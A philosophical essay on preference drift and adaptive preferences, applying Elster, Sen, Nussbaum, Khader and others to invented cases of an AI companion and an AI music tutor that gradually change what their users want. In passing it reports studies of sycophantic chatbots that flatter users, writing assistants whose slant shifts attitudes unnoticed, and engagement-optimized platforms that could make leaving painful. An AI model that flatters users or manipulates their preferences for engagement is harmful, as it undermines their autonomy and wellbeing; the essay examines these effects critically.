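# Adaptive preferences and which self should judge preferences changed by AI

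## What preference drift is and who could judge it

Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants, in steps too small to notice or decide on one at a time. Jobs, marriages, neighbourhoods and ageing all cause it in ordinary life. AI systems are a newer source, because many people now talk with the same assistant, tutor or companion every day for months or years, and the system adapts to them while they get used to it.

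Suppose someone's preferences drift until she wants a life she would once have turned down. This could count as a loss or an improvement, depending on whether we judge it by the values she held before, the values she holds now, or the values she would hold if she had all the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers debated versions of this problem long before chatbots existed. Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who come to be satisfied with the little they have, and L. A. Paul wrote about experiences that change the values of the people who have them. The problem now also arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The usual approach is to have a system satisfy its user's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that it is unclear what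 "alignment" with a person means once that person's preferences change.

### Preferences, values and drift

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a particular person holds it and that it compares one thing with another. A woman who would rather have tea than coffee has a preference, but simply liking tea is not one because it involves no comparison.

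Values are more abstract than attitudes. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, treat values as goals that hold across situations and that people weigh against other goals, whereas an attitude concerns a particular object. A man may value both his career and his marriage, and find out which matters more to him only when he is offered a better job in a city where his wife does not want to live. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a ranking of preferences leaves out much of what matters to them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish four layers, which can conflict: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments about what sort of person to be, and abstract values. In everyday speech, "preference" can refer to any of these. This broad sense is useful for discussing slow change,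 because a shift in someone's evening habits may or may not involve a change in their values.

An old example in the encyclopedia, used there for a different purpose, shows how small steps add up in preference drift. It involves a thousand cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anybody can taste the difference between the first and the last. In drift, the drinker changes instead of the coffee. This month's wants feel just like last month's, so there is never a good moment to object.

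*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses "cognitive drift" for slow changes in beliefs, confidence and interpretation over repeated use of AI, and "behavioral drift" for the changes in judgment and decision that follow. Preference drift may accompany both, but it is different because a person can believe the same facts as before and want something else.

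### Changes of other kinds

Much of what looks like a change in preference is a change in belief. Someone who wants fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities will stop wanting it if she comes to think otherwise, but she will still want healthy teeth for their own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, call her preference for the toothpaste derived and her preference for healthy teeth fundamental, meaning that it does not rest on any further preference.

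A change of means is similar. People often keep the same goal but change how they pursue it when circumstances change. A swimmer whose pool closes may take up running. If all she ever wanted was to keep fit, she now prefers running to swimming because the pool closed, and her underlying goal is the same.

We can set these cases aside because they are easy to judge. If the woman drops fluoride because of a false rumour, she has made a mistake by a standard she accepted before the rumour and still accepts after it, and she would want to know. When a fundamental preference changes, there may be no standard that the person accepts both before and after the change.

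When new information changes a person's preferences, the change is not always only a matter of belief. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses the taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The news changed the person without giving them a reason to think parties were worse than before.

Some economists deny that fundamental preferences change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes can account even for addiction and fashion. In their model, a heroin user always wants the same good, which they call euphoria, but past use has made it harder to produce. One can always build a model like this. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the extra assumptions soon become as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace. They also point out that heroin could alter preferences directly through a known physical route. Their reply seems right.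 Even someone who sides with Stigler and Becker still has to decide whether to trust the addict's ranking from before or after the addiction.

Temptation is a different matter again, since there the ranking does flip, but only for a while. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), gives the example of somebody who plans to watch one episode of a TV show over a coffee break and then get back to work. From best to worst, her rankings run:

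- at the start of the break: one episode, no episodes, two episodes
- after the first episode: two, one, none
- after the second: one, none, two

Thoma argues that this is harder than it looks. If rationality means acting well by one's preferences, then the standard changes during the break, and the second episode is the right choice by the preferences of that moment. Still, the person before the break and the person afterwards agree with each other, which gives an onlooker some basis for judging the choice. In drift, the new ranking stays, so the earlier and later selves disagree.

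A single conversation with an AI system can temporarily change a person's preferences. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults give advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbot groups then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 of a standard deviation. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Such a brief change is not drift, and the experiment does not show whether hundreds of these conversations would add up to it.

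### Evidence over a month

Longer trials have found changes that look more like preference drift. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. In the personal group, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could pick both). These shares hardly changed in the non-personal group.

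Some of that may be learning. In shorter experiments by the same researchers, people who spent five minutes with an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Learning is a poorer explanation for the results of a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. Participants at first rated the eager versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, and the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet the people who had talked with the eager versions ended the month more inclined to seek out AI companionship, with no measurable gain in emotional or social health. Both trials rely mostly on self-reports,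 and a month is short, but they are enough to show that the question is real.

### Two constructed cases

Real users differ in too many ways at once for a clean comparison, so it helps to have two invented ones.

In the companion case, a woman moves for work to a city where she knows nobody. She installs an AI companion, an app that chats with its user the way a friend or partner might, and plans to keep it until she makes friends. In the evenings she tells it about her day. When colleagues ask her out she sometimes goes, but the dinners take slightly more effort than she remembers, and the next time she is a little readier to stay in. She never decides to live without friends. Two years later she would rather spend an evening with the companion than with people, she turns down invitations without regret, and she is content. She would have deleted the app if someone had shown her this life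 in the week she arrived.

Her contentment is an assumption, and possibly a generous one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. With no control group and so many people missing from the second round, the survey cannot show that the companions were the cause. Her contentment is what makes the case hard, since there would be little to argue about if she were miserable.

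In the music case, a man who likes tuneful songs asks an AI tutor to teach him about music. He finds dissonant string quartets ugly and half suspects that people who claim to enjoy them are pretending. Each week the tutor picks slightly less familiar pieces and tells him what to listen for. After two years he loves the quartets, spends most of his free evenings listening to them, and is glad he changed. At the beginning he would have refused the change because he would have expected to spend those evenings listening to noise.

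In both stories, an AI system played a part in the change. Neither person ever decided on the result, and both would have declined it beforehand, but both approve of it now.

### Three candidate judges

The earlier self is the person with the values held before the change. "Selves" is shorthand, since the woman and the man are each one person throughout. In the companion case, the earlier self seems like the obvious judge. The woman wanted to find friends, and the app was a stopgap until she did. The companion also hadn't influenced her values in that first week, so nobody can suspect it of having produced the verdict.

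But letting the earlier self judge would also condemn the music lessons. Before them, the man had a firm opinion of the quartets but could barely hear what was in them. If that opinion settles the matter, hardly anyone should ever acquire a taste, and a tutor that deferred to it would have kept playing him the songs he already knew. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a general form of this worry, that an AI that anchors users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which people grow. The choice of date also seems arbitrary. His old tastes came from the radio and his school friends, by steps he did not choose either, and it is hard to see why the values he held on the day he opened the app should be the authoritative ones.

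Perhaps the judge should be the later self, the person with the values held after the change, because that person has to live the life in question. The man has now heard both kinds of music properly, and he endorses his new taste in the philosophical sense, which means that he has the desire and also approves of it when he considers it. It would be strange to tell him that he is worse off for loving the quartets.

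The woman endorses her new preference too, but her approval is less reassuring because it came from the process being examined. If approval afterwards is enough, an influence that changes people thoroughly passes the test more easily than one that changes them partly and leaves them with regrets. Her preference also began when she had nobody else to talk to, so it may be what Elster called an adaptive preference, a liking for an available option that formed because other options were unavailable. How far we can trust people's approval of their own changes is partly a question for psychologists.

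Many people will feel uneasy about the woman and pleased for the man. Neither of the judges considered so far would share that reaction, since the earlier self rejects both changes and the later self accepts both. The reaction may be mere snobbery, because string quartets have more prestige than chatbots. If it is more than that, its justification has to come from something other than either self's judgment.

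The third candidate is the idealized self, the person as they would be with full information and without errors of reasoning. Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this self's preferences as those someone would have after thorough deliberation, calm and clear-headed, with every relevant fact. The idealized self could in principle tell the cases apart. Perhaps the woman would want friends again if she saw plainly what ten years without them would be like, and the man would keep listening to the quartets, knowing what they have to offer.

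Asking what a person would want with full information might settle which self should judge, but the encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out anyone's ideally considered preferences. The two cases show that missing data is not the only difficulty, because we also have to choose which self to idealize. Given all the facts, the woman who has just arrived may still put friends first, and the woman two years later may still put the companion first, because they disagree about what to want and facts alone need not settle that. Their idealized selves would then disagree just as the earlier and later selves did. In the man's case, it is unclear what "full information" includes. A description of the quartets will not tell him what it is like to love them. If he must have loved them to count as fully informed, his idealized self has already been through the change it was supposed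 to judge.

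## Elster on preferences that adjust to what is available

We could ask how a change in a person's preferences came about, instead of which of their selves should judge it. The Norwegian social theorist Elster (1983) took this approach in *Sour Grapes*, whose central chapter had appeared in a slightly different form as *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). He criticized the version of utilitarianism in which society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. He asked why wants should decide the matter if people adjust them to what they can get.

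Elster's example is the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian would find no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them, so it seems wrong to use his preference to justify keeping them from him.

### How the fox changes his mind

Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with. The mind can ease this by lowering the value of whatever is out of reach, and Elster thinks this happens without the person noticing. He compares it to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for how people relieve the discomfort of clashing attitudes. The fox doesn't decide to stop wanting grapes, but is moved by something like a drive. Because the person doesn't control the process, it tends to go too far, and people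 end up wanting less than they could have had. It also tends to make them value the unavailable options less, when it could have made them value the available ones more.

Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fable is slightly misleading, because the fox is also wrong to believe that the grapes are sour. In a purer case, the fox would know exactly how they taste and would no longer want them. Elster distinguishes false beliefs from adaptive preferences with the example of somebody who fails to get a promotion. He may tell himself, falsely, that his superiors fear his ability, or he may form an adaptive preference by deciding that the top job isn't worth having.

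### Similar changes with different causes

He might also rearrange his life on purpose to enjoy the free time the lesser job leaves him. That would be character planning, the deliberate changing of one's own desires, which Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend. The planner notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a desire about his desires. Elster does not object to this, although he warns in the preface to *Sour Grapes* that there are limits to what it can achieve. The planner and the fox may end up with the same preference, so in general only its history shows which of them holds it.

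Learning is harder to separate from adaptation, because both can follow a change of circumstances. Elster borrows Amartya Sen's case of a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city, although factories pay better. If he moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have found out what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster's test is to send him back. If he then prefers the countryside again, his preference for the city was adaptive, because it depended on his being there. Going back would not by itself undo a preference he had formed by learning.

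Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since an addiction can also outlast the circumstances that started it. When the change really is learning, he thinks the new preference should count for more than the old one, because the person has tried both lives. But he would not push this too far, because people who spent every other year of their childhood in the countryside would be better informed when choosing between town and country but would have less character.

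Elster uses the term precommitment for cases where people restrict their own options because of a preference they already have. For example, some couples who want to stay together marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Later, a couple may go on wanting to stay together only because leaving has become so hard. According to Elster, other people refuse to marry for that reason, because they want to be certain that their love is not adaptive.

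Unlike manipulation by others, adaptation starts with the person whose preferences change. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but Elster doubts that they cause it. He thinks the subjects come to want less because it spares them frustration. He condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants outright, as an attack on autonomy.

### Welfare before and after the Industrial Revolution

Elster's main argument against utilitarianism concerns industrialisation in Britain. He supposes that industrialisation made people's wants grow faster than their ability to satisfy them. The numbers below are invented to fit his assumptions. Each row shows how satisfied people would be in three societies, given the wants they have at the time.

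| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society | Industrial society with more for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants before industry | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Wants after industry | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people before industrialization live in the society they like best. Their grandchildren, who live after it, would hate to go back, but they can also picture something better than what they have. Their satisfaction is 6, compared with 8 for their grandparents.

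A utilitarian who looks only at rankings can't say which society is better, because the old one ranks higher by the old wants and the new one by the new wants. The earlier and later selves in the companion case reach the same deadlock. A utilitarian who adds up amounts of satisfaction concludes that people were better off before. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks that the grandparents were content because their wants had shrunk to fit their lives, and that their descendants were discontented but had wants that were more their own. He argues that if even the smallest loss of satisfaction always outweighed a gain in autonomy, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

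The argument depends on what caused the discontent. Elster concedes that people may have been unhappy because their hopes of getting ahead were inflated, and a utilitarian could dismiss such hopes as a mistake. He admits that this leaves a gap in his argument.

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, adds two objections. First, the table requires people in 1750 to rate a society that nobody had yet seen. (The man in the music case had the same problem with string quartets.) Second, Elster's signs of autonomy conflict. Elster holds that people whose wants go beyond their means are less likely to have adapted, which suggests that the industrial workers' preferences are autonomous. But he also proposes, tentatively, that a change in the available options should never reverse a strict preference between the same two things. A fox who gives up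 on grapes may become indifferent between raspberries and strawberries, but if he preferred raspberries before, he should not now prefer strawberries. The workers' preference between the old society and the new one did reverse, which counts against their autonomy.

Elster could reply that a reversal shows only that one of the two rankings is suspect, and that in this case it was the earlier one. This saves the example but weakens the test, because we cannot tell from a reversal alone which ranking to distrust. The woman in the companion case has reversed her ranking of friends and companion, and either her old preference or her new one could be the suspect one.

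### What is wrong with an adaptive preference

Elster says that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but he never defines autonomy. In the book he treats it as whatever is left after removing the desires that faulty mechanisms produce. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can see why the fox's mechanism is faulty. The fact that the fox's change was unconscious is not enough to explain the fault either, since people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous.

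Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. He argues that it is undermined by covert influence, which can explain someone's preference only while it stays hidden from them. He takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it for its taste. If somebody tells them about the adverts, they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may disown the desire and be left with a craving. In both cases, the explanation for their wanting ice cream has changed. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach. Character planning is not covert influence on Colburn's account, because the planner knows what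 he is doing.

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. He suspects Colburn of confusing what causes a preference with what justifies it. Someone who learns about the adverts may still think, correctly, that ice cream would be nice.

In 2009, Bruckner argued that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, and that it is often worth pursuing. On this view, whether she can keep the preference autonomously matters more than how she acquired it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game. Taking tennis away would plainly harm her, even though her preference for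 it began with coercion.

After reading Colburn, Bruckner said he would now be more explicit that the person must reflect on how the preference arose as well as on its content. This brings the two views close together, since Colburn worries about preferences that could not survive the discovery of their origin, and Bruckner now asks whether they do survive it. They may still disagree about a film-goer who never hears of the adverts but would not have cared if she had. Bruckner's view seems better there, because it is hard to say what she has lost.

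In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn summarises the idea, the planner can revise his reasons for ranking things, while the fox changes his ranking of one thing without reasoning about things of that kind. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) develops this with the example of a driver who cares more about fuel efficiency than about elegant interiors because she has a long commute. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, she has no reason to start caring more about interiors, since her commute is just as long. She can buy the elegant car and still wish she had the efficient one.

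This explains well what is odd about a sudden change of heart, but it may miss slow drift. In her first months, the woman with the companion might have preferred her evenings with the app while still believing that nothing matters more than friendship, which is the kind of misfit Bovens has in mind. After two years, her other opinions have had time to change too. She may sincerely think that people make too much of friendship, and her preference for the app then fits with her other opinions.

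### Drift when nothing is missing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list adaptation and drift as separate ways preferences change. A single change can involve both, and the companion case seems to, because the woman's wants moved towards the only company she had. She is better off than the fox in one respect, because she has some company, while he got nothing to eat. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as contact with another person did.

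Then her colleagues start inviting her to dinner, and her preference does not change back. By Elster's test this counts against adaptation, unless she had been missing something else. She had lacked close friends, and dinner with near-strangers is a different option. A fairer test would be a month among her old friends with the app still on her phone. Deleting the app would show less, because if she started to enjoy company again, that could be a new adaptation to life without the companion.

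Elster would also ask what purpose her loneliness served. He accepts more frustration than is good for people's happiness if their autonomy requires it. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues similarly about AI in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), writing that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they do not recognise. Had she been lonelier, she might have gone to more of the dinners. But this is a reason to put up with loneliness only if it leads to something good, and for some people it does not.

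In the music case, the man could still have played his old songs on any evening. According to Elster, if someone wants to do a thing and knows that he is free to do it and free not to, a lack of alternatives cannot have produced the want. The man's love of the quartets looks like learning, and it would probably last if he lost access to them for a year. So Elster, unlike the earlier and later selves, has grounds for treating the two cases differently, and he does not need to assume that quartets are better than chatbots.

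Freedom to do otherwise rules out only adaptation. Elster says that other disreputable mechanisms may still be at work, and they account for much of the drift that AI systems cause. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about public questions while an assistant suggested how to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the slant of the suggestions, and most did not notice the slant or its effect. They could have typed anything they liked, but the assistant changed which thoughts were easiest to write down.

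A new option can also make people less satisfied with an old one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which talking with sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them, made people less satisfied with their real social lives. Their friends were as available as before but seemed worse company by comparison.

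New options can even leave a person steadily worse off. Elster borrows the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's idea of someone so eager for change that each step looks like an improvement. Suppose he has 1/2 unit of one good and 3/2 units of another, and always wants more of whichever he has less of. He gladly trades this for 3/4 of the first and 1/2 of the second, then for 1/4 and 3/4, then for 3/8 and 1/4. His total has fallen from 2 units to 5/8 of a unit, yet a system that offered him these trades would have satisfied his preferences every time.

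Some cases lie between a shortage and a surplus of options. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes platforms that could learn which emotional states keep people engaged, tailor their persuasion to each user, and make leaving psychologically painful. Users of such a platform would be formally free to leave, but they may still adapt their preferences.

Such platforms also pose a problem for Elster's account of manipulation. He thought it a mistake to explain people's wants by how they benefit those in power, unless someone had deliberately produced those wants. His reasoning, as Mongin sets it out, is that biologists can explain an organ by its usefulness because natural selection connects the two, while social scientists have no comparable mechanism. But a system that tries many responses and keeps those that increase use would be such a mechanism. A user might then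 want more time with a companion because her wanting it benefits the company, even though nobody there planned to change her.

Elster's diagnosis, that wants shrink to fit a shortage, therefore covers only some of the ways AI systems change preferences, but his objection to counting satisfied wants applies to all of them. If a system helps produce the wants it then satisfies, a high satisfaction score may show only that it has made its users easy to please. This is true whether the system removes options, adds them or changes which ones people notice.

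### Whether telling users would help

Colburn's objection seems to suggest a simple remedy. If an influence is a problem because it stays hidden, companies could tell users that long use of an AI system may change what they want.

In a similar test, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being. The two explicit warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 of a standard deviation. They did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair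 the conflict. The warnings may still have had a small effect on how far people thought they were in the right, and a single conversation is much shorter than two years of drift. Still, in the writing-assistant experiments, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote also did not reduce its effect.

An influence that works just as well after a warning does not need to stay hidden, so on a strict reading the chatbot's influence may not be covert. But the warning banners described the chatbot in general, and nobody learned from them that flattery was the reason she now felt in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. Someone who thinks this way reads the warning and still believes she reached the verdict herself, so the real explanation remains hidden from her. A general notice about drift would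 probably fail for the same reason.

A specific explanation has a better chance. The man in the music case can learn exactly how the tutor changed his taste and still love the quartets as much. The woman would need to see something like a record of her own two years, showing the invitations she turned down alongside her lengthening evenings on the app. She might then find reasons for preferring the companion that do not depend on her having been alone when she started. In that case Colburn's objection would no longer apply, although he leaves open whether freedom from covert influence is enough for autonomy. Or she might disown the preference but still have it, like the film-goer who craves ice cream.

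## Sen, Nussbaum and Khader on contentment in deprivation

Many of the people who concern the Indian economist Amartya Sen never wanted what they lack, unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up, and the woman in the companion case, who used to want friends. They grew up without it, or heard early on that it was not for people like them. Their wants may never have changed. If so, their earlier and later selves want the same things, and both are content.

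Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains that someone with no prospect of a better life spares herself frustration by wanting only what she can get and taking pleasure in small things. He does not blame her for wanting little. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, says this account differs from Elster's because Sen also has in mind the underdog's need to survive. If economists measure how well off she is by her happiness or her satisfied desires, she may score well while she is still underfed. Sen concludes that the measure is at fault.

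He also thinks that low expectations help to keep people deprived. Members of a household cooperate to produce things, but their interests conflict over who gets them. Other things being equal, a woman who places less value on her own well-being gets less, and if she gets less schooling as a result, she bargains from a weaker position next time. Some writers had argued that the idea of personal welfare makes little sense in traditional societies, because a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare will talk about her family's. Sen replies that this attitude allows an unequal division to survive, and that illness is bad for her whether or not she thinks in terms of her own welfare. It is uncertain how much of the inequality this attitude explains. *Cooperative conflicts and gender relations*, which analyses games that husbands and wives played in southeast Uganda in 2005, questions the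 weight Sen gives to the low value women place on their own welfare.

### The Singur health survey

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949) published the results, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* gives the figures that Sen uses. Among widowers, 45.6% ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, and none chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective answer. Yet widows in India tended to have worse health and nutrition than most people.

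Nussbaum points out that the gap could also come from the men. A widower whose wife had always looked after him may feel unusually discontented once nobody does. The comparison also assumes that these particular widows were in poor health, but Nussbaum's account supports this only with a general claim about widows. Even the general claim depends on what one measures. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* (1997) found no evidence that widows were concentrated in poor households, as measured by spending per head. But a household average doesn't show how food is divided within the household, which was Sen's concern.

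Other health surveys give mixed support. Sen later compared the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longevity but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar had poor schools and clinics and some of the lowest rates. People in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Sen inferred that education and medical care help people notice when they are ill.

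Comparisons between individuals mostly show the opposite. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes a study in which Indians with no education were about 2.5 times as likely as the most educated to report being sick in the previous 15 days. The paper's own analysis of a 2014 survey also found more reported illness among disadvantaged people. In Kerala, however, a study it reviews found that the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending group.

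None of this refutes Sen, since poor people could report more illness than rich people and still report less than they actually have. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to question people and have doctors examine them. Srinivasan and colleagues write that nobody has yet established how the two kinds of assessment relate. The Singur figures illustrate Sen's argument well but do not prove it.

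There is better evidence that hardship affects what people choose. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that, among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But the development researcher David Clark concludes that the available evidence does not show that all poor people adapt.

### Capabilities and Nussbaum's list

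Sen proposes looking at what people are able to do and be. He uses "functionings" for things such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Someone fasting may be as hungry as someone starving, but the person fasting could eat. A starving person who is content with hunger still lacks that opportunity.

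Sen has been unwilling to commit to a list of the capabilities that matter, but Nussbaum has drawn up a list of ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachments; practical reason (working out one's own idea of a good life and planning by it); affiliation with other people, which includes friendship; a relationship with nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. Nussbaum wants constitutions to guarantee these capabilities to everyone.

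Nussbaum developed her argument partly through women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and she did not protest because she took this to be how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to look at their situation differently. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum calls this change progress, though if we went only by how satisfied the women felt, we might have to say that the programme had harmed them.

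The women's earlier selves cannot support that verdict, because they saw nothing wrong. Their later selves do support it, but Nussbaum does not want the case for clean water to wait until people ask for it. Their idealized selves would surely want clean water, because they would know what dirty water does. Nussbaum grants that adding facts and correcting mistakes partly solves the problem, but she argues that philosophers who try to go further rely on values they have not admitted to.

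Nussbaum criticizes Richard Brandt, who proposed to find people's rational desires by repeatedly confronting them with the facts, without evaluative language. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thinks this exaggerated desire would weaken if the man understood where it came from. Nussbaum asks how anyone can call the desire exaggerated without a view about how much money matters. If we need such a view anyway, it is better to state and defend it, as she tries to do with her list of capabilities.

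The list also lets Nussbaum be more selective than Elster, who distrusts wants that shrink to fit what is available. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. She gave up this ambition when she saw that she couldn't achieve it, and she thinks such adjustments are often for the best. The women's case is different because people have a right to clean water but no right to be a great soprano.

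So the standard is external to the person, although Nussbaum does not ignore what people want. She thinks politics should come from what matters to people, and it counts in the programme's favour that the women would not choose to go back. But their wants only support the list, and Nussbaum could still use it to condemn their old situation even if they had stayed content with it.

### Khader's definition

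The philosopher Serene Khader builds an outside standard into the definition of an adaptive preference. Ingrid Robeyns quotes the definition in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. It has three conditions:

- The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- It formed in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
- We do not think she would have formed it in better conditions.

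Khader limits her account to basic flourishing because cultures agree more about the basics than about the best way to live. According to the review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sees the problem as how the person's life goes and does not question the person's autonomy. A woman can choose sensibly among bad options and still end up with a preference that is bad for her.

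Khader also thinks outsiders often misjudge such cases. They may blame a person's psychology when the obstacle is in her circumstances. They may fail to see that she is giving up one good thing to get another, or fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture or class. Khader therefore asks development workers who suspect an adaptive preference to talk with the people concerned about how it affects their lives before deciding anything. If the suspicion holds up, the workers and the people concerned look for a way to change things together.

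### Paternalism and bargaining

One objection is that outsiders should not tell women what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that her list guarantees opportunities, which people are free not to use. She adds that leaving existing preferences alone is not neutral, since custom and intimidation have already shaped them.

The first reply works well for clean water, because the women did not have it, but less well when someone already has an opportunity and doesn't use it. Robeyns points out that a person with adaptive preferences may have a capability but believe that it is closed to her, or that she ought not to choose it. If we assess only capabilities, we will count her not using it as a free choice. Nussbaum's safeguard against paternalism therefore misses some adaptive preferences. Khader's approach is a reasonable compromise, since it allows an outsider to raise the question without imposing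 an answer.

Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), criticizes how Western writers picture women in other cultures, either as prisoners of patriarchy or as dupes who have fully accepted its values. She discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil in public. They find the veil uncomfortable and resent some of the limits on their movements, but they also value the respectability and standing that come with it. Narayan thinks they are bargaining within limits and know what they gain and lose.

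In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) defends Jayamma on similar grounds. Baber, who is dieting, no longer craves cheese but would eat it if it weren't fattening, so she still prefers it to tofu. Similarly, Jayamma may have stopped yearning for a better job but would take one at once. If so, her calm does not show that she prefers the job she has. A utilitarian who counts preferences rather than feelings can see that she is badly off without consulting a list of what is good for people. Baber adds that Nussbaum was speculating when she wrote that Jayamma seemed to have no concept of her own rights.

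*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* likewise argues that we should stop counting forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences. In its example, a mother cannot feed her daughter and realises that the girl will survive only if she marries a man with money. The mother may think such marriages are terrible and still have good reason to arrange one.

Baber's account of Jayamma is persuasive, but it does not cover everyone. The sixteen-year-olds in Burchardt's study could have stayed in education, but many of those from deprived backgrounds did not. Baber could say that they would have stayed if they had known more, since by "preference" she means what a person would choose after deliberating with all the relevant information. But she would then be relying on the idealized self, with the difficulties that brings.

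### Barnes on disability

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, but others often discount this on the grounds that they have adapted. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that this dismissal assumes disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would also let someone dismiss the contentment of gay people by assuming that their lives must be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* entry similarly holds that a definition of disability must not stipulate that it is harmful, because that would leave nothing to investigate.

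This is a serious problem for a list of capabilities. If the list includes the use of the senses, a deaf person who is happy to be deaf may appear to lack something everyone should have. Khader's first condition has the same problem if an outsider decides in advance what flourishing requires.

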